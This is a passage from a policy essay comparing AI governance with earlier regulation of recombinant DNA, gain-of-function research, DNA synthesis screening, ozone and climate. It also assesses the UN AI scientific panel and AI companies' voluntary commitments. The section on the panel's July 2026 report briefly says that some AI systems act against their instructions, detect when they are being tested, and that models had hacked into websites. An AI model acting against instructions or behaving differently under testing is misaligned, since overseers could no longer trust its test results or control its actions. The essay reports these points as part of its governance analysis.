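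### Responsible science or a way to avoid legislation

Admirers see Asilomar as a model of responsible science. The National Library of Medicine credits the guidelines with preventing problems while leaving researchers as free as possible, and Berg thought caution at the start helped the technology succeed. The scientists did give up experiments they wanted to do, before anyone had shown those experiments were dangerous.

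Critics see a profession protecting itself from outside control. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg recalling that researchers feared a public debate would bring "crippling restrictions on molecular biology". Some supporters count avoiding legislation as an achievement, and *Pathogen Security* credits scientists with having "avoided restrictive legislation" by acting first.

These readings are compatible, since Berg and his colleagues could sincerely worry about an epidemic and also want to keep politicians out of their laboratories. The critics are right that a small network (an epistemic community, in Haas's terms) defined the problem, since the same people chose the agenda and supplied much of the early advice. But the scientists also gave the government some control by asking for a government committee and accepting rules tied to their grants. The recombinant DNA rules therefore held without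 a federal statute, but public authorities had a great deal of power to back them. NIH could cut off funds, Cambridge could close a laboratory, and for about two years Congress seemed ready to impose harsher rules.

### The fight over bird flu papers

In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin found that altered forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. The US National Institutes of Health helped fund both teams. The public dispute began only when the teams tried to publish, after they had made the viruses.

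That December, a board of outside experts that advises the US government recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* leave out the details that others would need to repeat the work. The board could only advise. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, which they extended to about a year. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication, and in March the American board reversed its recommendation, approving a revised version of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

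The researchers kept their pause, as Berg's generation had. But they could not agree with the security experts on what was safe to publish, and flu specialists had an obvious stake in the decision. The firmest legal control came from the Dutch government, which told Fouchier he needed an export licence to send his paper abroad. He applied under protest and received one.

The US government spent the next 13 years revising its rules for such research.

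| Date | What the US government did | Whom it covered |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Told agencies to review work on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins for possible misuse | Research with federal funding |
| October 2014 | Stopped new funding for work likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | Research with federal funding, with a request that others pause too |
| December 2017 | Lifted the pause and introduced a special review before funding | Research funded by the health department |
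| May 2024 | Published a broader policy, due to start a year later | Research with federal funding |
| May 2025 | Ordered a replacement for that policy and paused the most dangerous work in the meantime | Research with federal funding, with a plan to follow for the rest |

The 2014 pause followed a series of accidents at government laboratories, including one in which staff may have been exposed to live anthrax. As in the 1970s, officials relied almost entirely on their power to withhold funding.

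President Trump signed the latest order on 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to start. It ended federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. A researcher who broke the rules could lose access to federal life-science grants for up to five years. The order gave officials 120 days to write the replacement policy and 180 days to plan how to govern research that receives no federal funding, including any new law they would need.

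NIH told its grant holders to identify affected projects by the end of June, and in July it suspended dozens of them, some on tuberculosis. The government then missed its September deadline for the new policy. Researchers had lost the old policy and were working under a pause with unclear limits, so government control was both strict and badly defined. Even after the order, no general federal law covered dangerous experiments that the government didn't fund, a gap Congress had tried to close in 1977.

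### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order are well placed to stop misuse, because a design on a computer can do no biological harm until someone makes the molecule. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) calls DNA synthesis a critical control point. It is becoming harder to guard because benchtop machines let some users make DNA themselves.

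In 2009, before any government required gene synthesis companies to screen orders, five of them formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and adopted a common screening protocol. Members agreed to compare orders with a database of dangerous sequences and to check who their customers were. They said they represented about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. The US health department published similar voluntary guidance the next year.

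But a company that screens has to pay experts to examine suspicious orders, and it may lose impatient customers to a supplier that doesn't screen. Screening can also miss suspicious orders. MIT researchers tested 38 suppliers with the FBI's approval, and 36 shipped disguised fragments of the extinct 1918 flu virus, none of them dangerous alone. The result suggests that a promise to screen offers little protection unless someone tests the screening.

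In 2023 President Biden's executive order on AI called for stronger rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA, partly because AI might help people design dangerous molecules. Under the framework that followed in April 2024, federally funded researchers would have to buy only from suppliers that screened their orders. Suppliers would have had a commercial reason to comply, even though the framework did not regulate them directly. Trump's May 2025 order told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan again called for tying federal funding to screening.

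Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening a legal duty. So the industry took the lead on the technical rule, and 16 years later governments were still working out how to make everyone follow it. The rule also needs updating. Chan and colleagues warn that AI can produce sequences that work like known hazards but look too different for older screening systems to recognise.

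### The warning about mirror life

Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things generally use only one form of each. Chemists already make some mirror-image molecules, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down more slowly. A whole mirror bacterium would be much more dangerous, because immune systems might fail to recognise it and it could spread widely if it escaped.

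In December 2024, 38 scientists, including Nobel laureates, published this warning in *Science*. Some of them had hoped to create mirror cells themselves. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, and they recommended that nobody try to build one without strong new evidence that it would be safe. They also asked funders not to pay for such work, but left research on mirror molecules free to continue.

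Governments have been slow to respond. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium in 2025, but its advice is not binding. By the end of that year, no major government had passed a law against making mirror bacteria. Scientists seem to have kept to the norm so far, but this has been easy because nobody can make mirror bacteria yet and no company makes money from them.

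### Where the comparison with AI holds and fails

The comparison between biology and AI is stronger on the number of people involved than on most other points. Berg could bring many of the leading researchers in his field to one conference centre. Frontier AI has fewer main developers, with about five leading laboratories in the United States, so an agreement among them is at least practical. Smaller AI systems are much more scattered. Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries. Of the leading tools that the analysts examined in detail and classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5 per cent were fully open-source.

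The comparison fails most clearly on public funding. NIH could enforce its guidelines because biologists needed its grants. Frontier AI companies rely on investors and customers instead, which makes them more like Genentech than Stanford. To gain similar influence over them, a government would have to set conditions on its own purchases, restrict access to its market or require a licence. American regulators could copy the 2024 DNA framework by letting public bodies buy AI only from developers that pass outside tests. That would work best on companies with large government contracts.

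The commercial stakes in AI are also much higher than they were at Asilomar. In 1975 no company sold a medicine made with recombinant DNA, so a pause delayed scientists' work and perhaps lost them a discovery. Within two years a race to make insulin had begun and brought a breach of the rules. AI developers already earn billions of dollars from the kind of model that a pause would delay, so their voluntary promises face commercial pressure from the start, while biologists' rules met it only later. But Biogen's choice of Cambridge suggests that companies about to spend heavily may accept strict rules if the rules are stable.

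AI is also easier to copy. Producing a dangerous microbe takes a laboratory, trained staff and materials, all of which officials can inspect. Anyone with suitable computers can run a model whose files are public, and its developer can't recall them. Even companies that keep their files private lose their lead quickly. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in 13 months. Abiri concludes that countries gain little by giving up safety for speed, because rivals soon catch up. A developer could instead fear that it would lose its lead if it paused even briefly.

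At a 2025 meeting for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary, more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on the data used to train biological AI. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose five levels of control, similar to the containment levels of the 1970s. Most biological data would stay open, but only approved researchers could use the most dangerous new data, and only inside secure computer systems. Bloomfield and colleagues want the controls to apply before data become generally available, because widely copied files, unlike bacteria in a laboratory flask, cannot all be destroyed.

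## Does scientific agreement move governments? The record on ozone, climate and AI

In June 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a warning about spray cans and refrigerators. A month later, Berg and his colleagues asked biologists to postpone some of their experiments. The biologists could stop the risky work themselves, but Molina and Rowland needed governments to restrict an industry.

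The second factual question behind the dispute over AI norms is whether governments act when scientists agree. Their response to ozone depletion is the best evidence that they do, and their response to climate change is the obvious counterexample.

### How the ozone treaty came about

Molina and Rowland studied chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap gases that manufacturers used as propellants and coolants. Almost nothing breaks these gases down near the ground, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light knocks chlorine atoms off them. A single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules because the reaction leaves it unchanged. Ozone blocks much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Nobody had measured any ozone loss when the two chemists published their work.

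Americans soon bought fewer aerosol cans, and in 1978 the US government banned CFCs in most of them. Then the effort stalled. The US National Academy of Sciences kept revising its estimate of how much ozone the gases would eventually destroy, from about 16 per cent in 1979 to between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research but not to cuts. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about a third.

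On 16 September 1987, two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, under which industrial countries would halve their production and use of CFCs by the end of the century. The negotiators didn't yet know what had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Research aircraft were flying through it that month, collecting the evidence that later convinced most scientists that chlorine was the cause. Governments therefore agreed to the first cuts based on a theory and an alarming observation.

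Those cuts were too small to save the ozone layer, but the drafters had made the treaty easy to tighten. Expert panels review the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years. Governments can then speed up the cuts for any chemical already on the list. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote binds every member without a new round of ratification. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996 for industrial countries. In 2016 they added hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs but warm the climate.

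Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gives much of the credit to the technology panel. Engineers from companies that used CFCs sat on the panel and found that many uses could end sooner and more cheaply than expected. Electronics firms, for example, found they could clean circuit boards with water or skip the cleaning altogether. This is good evidence that company experts can improve a safety rule, although governments had already decided that CFC use must fall.

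The treaty also gave countries economic reasons to join. Members could not buy CFCs from non-members, and later could not sell to them either. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to cover the added cost of switching. Donors promised $160 million for the first three years, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992.

DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, promised in 1975 to stop production if science showed a danger to health, and spent the next decade arguing that science had not shown one. In 1986 it supported international limits. In early March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify a dramatic cut. Less than three weeks later, after a panel of more than 100 scientists had reported ozone losses well beyond Antarctica, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

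The science clearly affected when DuPont came to support limits on CFCs, but the company also had commercial reasons. CFCs brought in about 2 per cent of its revenue, and it hoped to sell more expensive substitutes once the law had removed CFCs from the market. It also preferred a global rule to an American one that would spare its European rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic share that preference for a global rule, but frontier models are most of their business and they have no substitute to sell.

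Every member of the United Nations has since ratified the protocol, and countries have ended about 99 per cent of the use of the chemicals it controls. UN scientists expect the ozone layer to recover to its 1980 state around 2040 over most of the world, and around 2066 over Antarctica. In 2018, however, researchers measuring the air at remote stations found that somebody was making a banned CFC again. Others traced much of it to eastern China, and the emissions then fell. The researchers could measure the air without anyone's permission, but checking whether a developer is training a dangerous model requires access to the developer's computers.

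### Experts, or costs and benefits

Haas used the ozone treaty to test his theory of epistemic communities. In *Banning Chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), he credits a network of atmospheric scientists and like-minded officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the UN Environment Programme with pushing the American government towards strong controls. In his account, their findings also finally changed DuPont's position.

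Cass Sunstein, a law professor who later oversaw regulation in the Obama White House, offers a rival explanation in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). He compares what the United States stood to gain and lose from the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, and the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty it never ratified. The figures are in billions of dollars, at 1985 prices for Montreal and 1990 prices for Kyoto.

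| | Montreal | Kyoto |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | 3,575 | 12 |
| Costs to the United States | 21 | 325 |
| Net result | +3,554 | −313 |
| Net result if the United States acted alone | +1,352 | −325 |

A dollar spent on the Montreal Protocol would have returned about $170, and a dollar spent on the Kyoto Protocol about four cents. It is just as important that the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had. In the testing game between two AI developers, by contrast, each did better by skipping tests whatever the other did.

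There is some direct evidence that officials made this calculation. Several members of the Reagan administration opposed a strong treaty, and the interior secretary reportedly suggested hats and sunglasses instead. A study by the president's own economists helped defeat them by showing that the treaty's benefits would far exceed its costs.

But Sunstein's figures for Montreal depend on the work of Molina, Rowland and their successors, without which officials would have had no benefits to count. Most of the benefit came from skin cancer deaths that the EPA expected the treaty to prevent, more than five million in the United States by 2165.

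The Kyoto figures are a weaker explanation of what happened. They come from a model that the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer published in 2000, and the Clinton administration had expected much lower costs. The Senate had voted 95–0 in 1997 against any climate treaty that spared developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. Senators were worried about cost, but they also thought the deal was unfair.

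Still, climate scientists were at least as well organised as ozone scientists, yet the United States treated the two treaties very differently, so expert agreement can't be the whole explanation. It seems to move governments when it shows them that the drawbacks of acting are small compared with the harm it would prevent. For AI, nobody has a trusted estimate of either. Officials who believe that slowing down means losing to China will consider the drawbacks very large.

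### How the IPCC agrees on a text

Two UN agencies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Its 195 member governments agree on the outline of each report and nominate authors. Several hundred volunteer scientists then assess published studies, and the IPCC does no research of its own. The 2021 volume on physical science had 234 authors, who answered more than 78,000 review comments.

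Each volume has a short summary for policymakers, which governments must approve line by line. Delegates and authors meet for a week or more, and they approve a sentence only when no government objects to it. The authors can refuse a change that contradicts the underlying chapters. At Madrid in 1995, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait objected to a sentence about whether people were already changing the climate. After a long argument over which adjective to use, the delegates agreed that the evidence "suggests a discernible human influence on global climate".

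According to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), officials who have argued over every sentence in this procedure find it easier to use the findings in their own policies, and they build working relationships with one another. It's also hard for a government to dismiss a text that its own delegate approved.

The process is slow and sometimes removes content. Pouget and colleagues note that a full round typically takes five to seven years, and that critics have accused the IPCC of playing down climate impacts for political compromise. In 2014, governments cut about three quarters of the summary's section on international cooperation. Robert Stavins, an economist who had led work on the underlying chapter, suggested calling the result a "Summary by Policymakers". Governments also removed charts that grouped countries' emissions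 by income.

Both of the 2014 cuts concerned who should do what. Governments have been much more willing to accept plain statements of physical science. In 2021 all of them, including the large oil producers, approved a sentence saying that human influence on warming was unequivocal. Line-by-line approval therefore does the most damage where a report comes close to assigning blame, and much of what people want to know about AI involves blame in this way.

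### Climate treaties and the emissions record

Governments have negotiated a climate treaty soon after three of the IPCC's major assessments.

| IPCC assessment | Treaty | What countries promised |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Framework Convention, 1992 | Industrial countries would aim to return to 1990 emissions by 2000 |
| 1995 | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Industrial countries would cut emissions by about 5 per cent from 1990 levels, on average, in 2008–2012 |
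| 2013–2014 | Paris Agreement, 2015 | Every country would set its own target, to keep warming well below 2°C and try for 1.5°C |

Governments signed the first climate treaty in 1992, two years after the IPCC thought it would need at least another decade to detect the extra warming beyond doubt. So scientific agreement did get governments to negotiate quite early.

Scientific agreement on climate has had much less effect on emissions. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by roughly two thirds, from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to about 38 billion in 2025. The Kyoto Protocol set binding targets only for industrial countries, and Canada withdrew when it was going to miss its target. The Paris Agreement requires nearly every country to set a target but has no penalty for missing it.

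Emissions might have risen further without the treaties. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2023 that greenhouse gas emissions would have risen by 16 per cent by 2030 under the policies of 2015, and that newer policies had reduced the expected rise to 3 per cent. Solar panels and batteries became far cheaper in those years, partly because governments had subsidised them, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement the treaties caused.

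Agreement on the science does not keep a government in a treaty either. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. That month President Trump also ordered the country's withdrawal from the 1992 convention and from the IPCC, whose summaries American delegates had approved for more than thirty years.

### The route through the courts

Campaigners who thought governments were ignoring the science went to court. In 2015 the Dutch charity Urgenda and about 900 citizens won a court order requiring the Netherlands to cut its emissions by at least 25 per cent from 1990 levels by 2020. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the order in 2019. The figure was the low end of the 25 to 40 per cent range that an IPCC report had given for industrial countries, which the Dutch government had accepted in international talks. Emissions fell by just over 25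 per cent by the deadline, partly because of the pandemic.

Suing a company proved harder. In 2021 a Dutch court ordered Shell to cut emissions by 45 per cent by 2030. In 2024 an appeal court agreed that the company had a duty to cut emissions but rejected the 45 per cent target, because it found no scientific agreement on the right percentage for a single oil company.

The largest case began in 2019 with 27 law students from Pacific islands, who persuaded the government of Vanuatu to seek an opinion from the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court. The General Assembly made the request without a vote in 2023. In July 2025 the judges unanimously advised that states have a legal duty to prevent significant harm to the climate. A state that fails to do so, for example by licensing or subsidising fossil fuels, may be breaking international law and may owe compensation. The judges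 treated the IPCC's reports as the best available science. The opinion isn't binding, though national courts can rely on it.

In these cases, campaigners also used scientific agreement to judge governments against findings those governments had approved. People who sue over AI, such as the plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge case, have nothing similar to cite. The General Assembly could ask the court about AI too, and no country could veto the request. But the judges would have far fewer treaties to interpret and no agreed measure of when a model is dangerous.

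### Two scientific reports on AI

Two efforts now try to do for AI some of what the IPCC does for climate. The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues (2026) describe the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as the work of more than 100 experts with full discretion over the content. The other is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly resolution that created it, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), asks for a yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe risks and options but can't tell governments what to choose.

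| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Climate change | Capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of all non-military AI |
| Governments' part in choosing people | They nominate authors | 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominate an adviser | The General Assembly appoints 40 members |
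| Who settles the text | Governments, line by line, for the summary | The experts, led by the chair | The members, by broad consensus |
| Time between main reports | Five to seven years | About a year | A year |

Before the UN panel existed, Pouget and colleagues listed the weak points of the first of these AI reports. It covered only risks from general-purpose systems, so it left out tools such as facial recognition. Few countries took part, most of them rich, and Ireland's representative found the general tone "excessively negative". Its writers could use only published sources and had no way to take in companies' confidential data.

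The UN panel addresses the complaints about scope and membership. The secretary-general chose its 40 members, at most two from any country or employer, from more than 2,600 candidates. They serve for three years and come from Burkina Faso, Chile and Saint Kitts and Nevis as well as the United States and China. Candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest, but the rules exclude only UN employees. Silvio Savarese of Salesforce and Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind are members.

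The two reports share some authors, as the earlier expert statements did. Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Balaraman Ravindran, an Indian computer scientist, worked on both reports.

### American objections

The General Assembly created the panel by consensus in August 2025, but the United States voted against its members about six months later. Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* gives the result as 117 to 2. Paraguay was the other opponent, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia. (Ukraine objected to the Russian member.)

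Lauren Lovelace of the US mission called the panel an overreach and said "AI governance is not a matter for the UN to dictate". This misdescribes the panel, whose mandate forbids it to dictate anything. Her complaint that the selection was not transparent is stronger, because the Assembly received a single list of 40 names to approve. However, the UN had published its criteria, and three of its bodies had reviewed the candidates.

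The vote on the AI scientific panel gives reason to doubt that science will bring governments together. The United States, which led the push for an ozone treaty and whose companies matter most in AI, voted against the panel before it had written anything.

### What the panel found in July 2026

The members wrote their preliminary report in about six weeks and released it on 1 July, five days before the first UN dialogue on AI. They expect to publish a full report in 2027. Ressa told reporters that the text was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because every finding had to win broad agreement.

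The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concludes that AI's capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. It finds no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems and reports growing evidence that some already act against their instructions. Models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes test results less reliable. Developers have begun to hold back models that exceed risk thresholds, but they set the thresholds themselves and nobody outside verifies them.

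The panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which officials need evidence to make good rules but may get it too late to act. Companies also hold much of the evidence, and government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share.

The panel acknowledges that it doesn't know how much AI raises the risk of a deliberate pandemic. It also counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from codes of ethics to binding laws, and found little evidence about which work. That is a serious gap for anyone who wants science to lead. The ozone panels could tell governments roughly how much chlorine a given cut would keep out of the atmosphere, but the AI panel can't yet say how much safer a testing law would make people.

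A reporter at the launch asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. According to the United Nations transcript, Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the work. A journalist from Agence France-Presse later objected that the IPCC had once concentrated on explaining the science without success. Bengio answered that truth gets distorted when people mix it with preferences, and cited the "political wrangling" over the IPCC's summaries.

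Both had a point. The separation protects the panel's credibility in countries that disagree about policy, and it leaves the choice of acceptable risk to governments. But the separation is less clear than Bengio suggests. The report compares AI with medicines and aircraft and says that, without independent outside assessment, safety depends largely on developers' goodwill, which most readers will take as advice.

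### The Geneva dialogue

The General Assembly had given the political half of the work to a separate forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, was far more inclusive than the earlier AI summits. It was open to all 193 member states, and Guterres later said that 111 of the countries taking part had never joined a discussion on AI before.

The delegates did not agree on much. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a study by three legal scholars of the official statements, found that the statement from the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, never mentioned human rights. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay all put human rights at the centre. The theme with the widest support was access to AI technology. Brookings reports that the White House adviser sent by the United States stressed adoption and economic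 growth.

Komaitis (2026), in *The Internet Had a North Star*, blames the lack of a shared goal. Engineers and governments who disagreed about censorship could agree that computer networks should connect, whereas countries at Geneva could not say what AI governance was for. He also complains that companies and campaigners could speak but had no part in the decisions. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, quotes Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, as saying that agreement among all 193 member states is "almost impossible".

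The dialogue also has a short mandate. It will meet once more, in New York in May 2027, after which the General Assembly may or may not renew the mandate. The co-chairs of that session must seek "common understandings" among governments on priorities, which would be much weaker than a treaty.

### What the panel can and cannot do that the IPCC can

The UN panel is much faster than the IPCC. It published within five months of its appointment, and it can issue short briefs at any time, as it did on the eve of a summit in November. No government can delete a chart from the panel's report. The panel also draws on preprints and company documents, which are often the only source on the newest models, while the IPCC relies mainly on peer-reviewed work.

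For the same reason, no government has accepted the report. A minister can ignore it without contradicting anything the ministry has signed, and a group suing the state, as Urgenda did, couldn't argue in court that the state had already agreed to the findings. The panel also may not cover military uses of AI, where rivalry between countries is sharpest. It has no treaty to serve and reports to a two-day discussion, whereas the Montreal Protocol's panels report to governments that can tighten the rules at their next meeting, and the IPCC's findings feed into regular climate talks.

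Pouget and colleagues warned in 2024 that a scientist-led UN report could dilute the discussion of AI's risks and still fail to gain the political support that the UN can offer. They advised the UN to involve governments closely, as the IPCC does, and to leave fast technical assessment to a separate group of scientists. Their worry about dilution looks overstated, because the July report discusses loss of control directly. The American vote suggests that they were right to worry about political support, though a government that dislikes the idea of UN involvement would probably have obstructed line-by-line talks too.

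The IPCC's timetable would in any case be far too slow for AI. One study that the AI panel cites found that the length of software task a leading AI system can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, it would grow three to eightfold between yearly reports, and more than a thousandfold over a six-year IPCC round, even at the slower speed. The AI panel's own figures stopped in May, and OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in the month the report appeared.

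The speed of AI development also weakens the most popular lesson from Montreal, that a treaty can start weak and grow stronger. Thirteen years passed between the first warning about CFCs and the first agreed cuts, and the ozone layer could still recover. If governments take thirteen years over AI, they will be regulating systems quite unlike the ones they began with, and they can't recall a model whose files are already public.

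If-then rules offer one way around this. Governments could agree now that if the panel reports a certain dangerous ability in a model, outside tests become compulsory within, say, 60 days. Nobody would then have to negotiate each sentence, and officials would still decide how much risk is acceptable. No government has proposed giving the UN panel this role.

### The call from Bridgetown

On 23 November 2026, António Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres asked governments to develop a shared framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight", as quoted in Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists what he wants in it, including common approaches to testing, basic transparency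 and independent evaluation of advanced models. According to WAM (2026), he spoke of making national approaches compatible through shared terms and comparable assessments, rather than writing one rulebook for everyone.

Governments are paying more attention to AI. In *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, tells Goldberg that 135 countries raised AI in their General Assembly speeches in September 2026, compared with about 50 a year earlier. Gill helped to organise the summit, so he has reason to stress the interest. He attributes the concern to models that had hacked into websites, and does not mention the panel's report. This fits what happened with ozone, where the hole over Antarctica influenced governments more in two years than the theory had in ten.

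Parts of the Bridgetown plan resemble the Montreal Protocol. Guterres has proposed a fund to help poorer countries test and use AI, with an initial target of about $3 billion. Mottley wants small states to buy a foreign model only if they can cut it off in an emergency. President Macron of France suggested requiring companies to accept the principles of the Paris Call, a declaration he had launched that month, before they could sell in a market. That would work like the protocol's trade ban, because a developer that refused would lose customers.

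So far these are only suggestions. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reports that the summit's declaration is a political appeal that names no donors for the fund, and that neither Washington nor Beijing has shown any sign of committing. The United States and China hold about 90 per cent of the computing power in the world's largest AI clusters, so a framework without them would miss most of what it is meant to control. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and his successor will have to persuade both governments.

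## Do companies keep safety promises that nobody enforces?

While governments discuss the framework that Guterres wants, American developers work mainly under their own promises and a few state laws. The third factual question behind the dispute over AI norms is whether developers keep those promises. If they do, governments could leave much of the work to them and concentrate on developers that refuse to promise anything.

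### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

The most thorough evidence concerns companies' promises to the Biden administration. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. Their eight commitments included attacking their own models to find dangers (red-teaming), reporting publicly on what the models can and can't do, and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

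Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. The White House had never defined what would count as keeping a commitment, so the researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company gives access to model weights only to staff who need it. They searched each company's own publications for evidence. Two of the researchers scored all 480 answers separately and agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

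The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI did best with 25 points out of 30, or 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent and Google with 77. Apple came last with 13 per cent, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the others. The Forum may help its members keep their promises, but they are also large companies under heavy scrutiny, so they might have scored well without it.

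| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures because Wang and colleagues give Palantir no points for security in one place and full marks in another. The score for marking content is inflated, since half the companies made no audio or image models and got most of the points automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84 per cent, which is still the best result. Most of those eight help run the coalition behind a shared labelling format. A common format is partly a coordination standard, so companies have their own reasons to follow it.

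The answers to individual questions show a similar pattern. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every danger on the White House's list, and only those two showed that they shared non-public information with the government. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology. This evidence suggests that companies mostly keep promises that require little of them or help them sell their products.

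### What public evidence misses

The study measures what companies disclose, which can differ greatly from what they do. Only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything. A developer might guard its weights well but keep quiet about it, because describing the defences could help a thief. The low security scores are therefore weak evidence of poor security.

The scores can also be too generous, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company contradicted it elsewhere. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

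OpenAI earned the point for advancing safety research. In July 2023 it had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. In May 2024, just after OpenAI disbanded the team, people familiar with it told Fortune that the company had repeatedly refused its requests for computing power and had never come close to providing the promised share. Researchers who relied on OpenAI's own publications could not have discovered this.

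Companies' own claims that they kept their promises are not reliable either. Salesforce said its rewards for reporting security flaws met one commitment, but did not say that the scheme covered its AI systems. Meta counted publishing information about its models as sharing it with other companies and governments.

The study can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because some companies might have done the same work without them. Wang and colleagues suggest that each signatory publish a report six months after making a promise, stating what it has done and what it would not have done otherwise. They also want promises to be precise and to fit the company making them, since it makes little sense to ask a company that mostly doesn't develop models to protect model weights better.

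### From Seoul to Paris

Companies have since signed three other important sets of promises. None carries a penalty.

| | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | White House accord, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signed | 16 companies at first, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and China's Zhipu | Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, with President Trump | Ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, with six countries and four other organisations |
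| Main promises | Publish a safety framework, and do not develop or release a model whose risks stay above its thresholds | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | Common methods of evaluation, outside testing, warnings about incidents and a way to shut models down |
| Who checks | Mostly the companies themselves | An auditor, with no rule on who chooses it | Independent evaluators and national authorities |

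Signatories to the Seoul commitments were to publish their frameworks by the next AI summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined, and by the end of 2025 METR counted 12 developers with published frameworks. xAI released a draft in time and promised a final version within three months, but took about six.

Google had a framework but was slow to publish safety results. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety document for the model about three weeks later. That August, sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking the promise it made in Seoul to be transparent. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments, and nobody had the authority to decide who was right.

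### The White House accord

The September 2026 agreement is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after President Trump's preferred name for AI. Its commitments fit on one page, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of them. Each company promises four layers of control:

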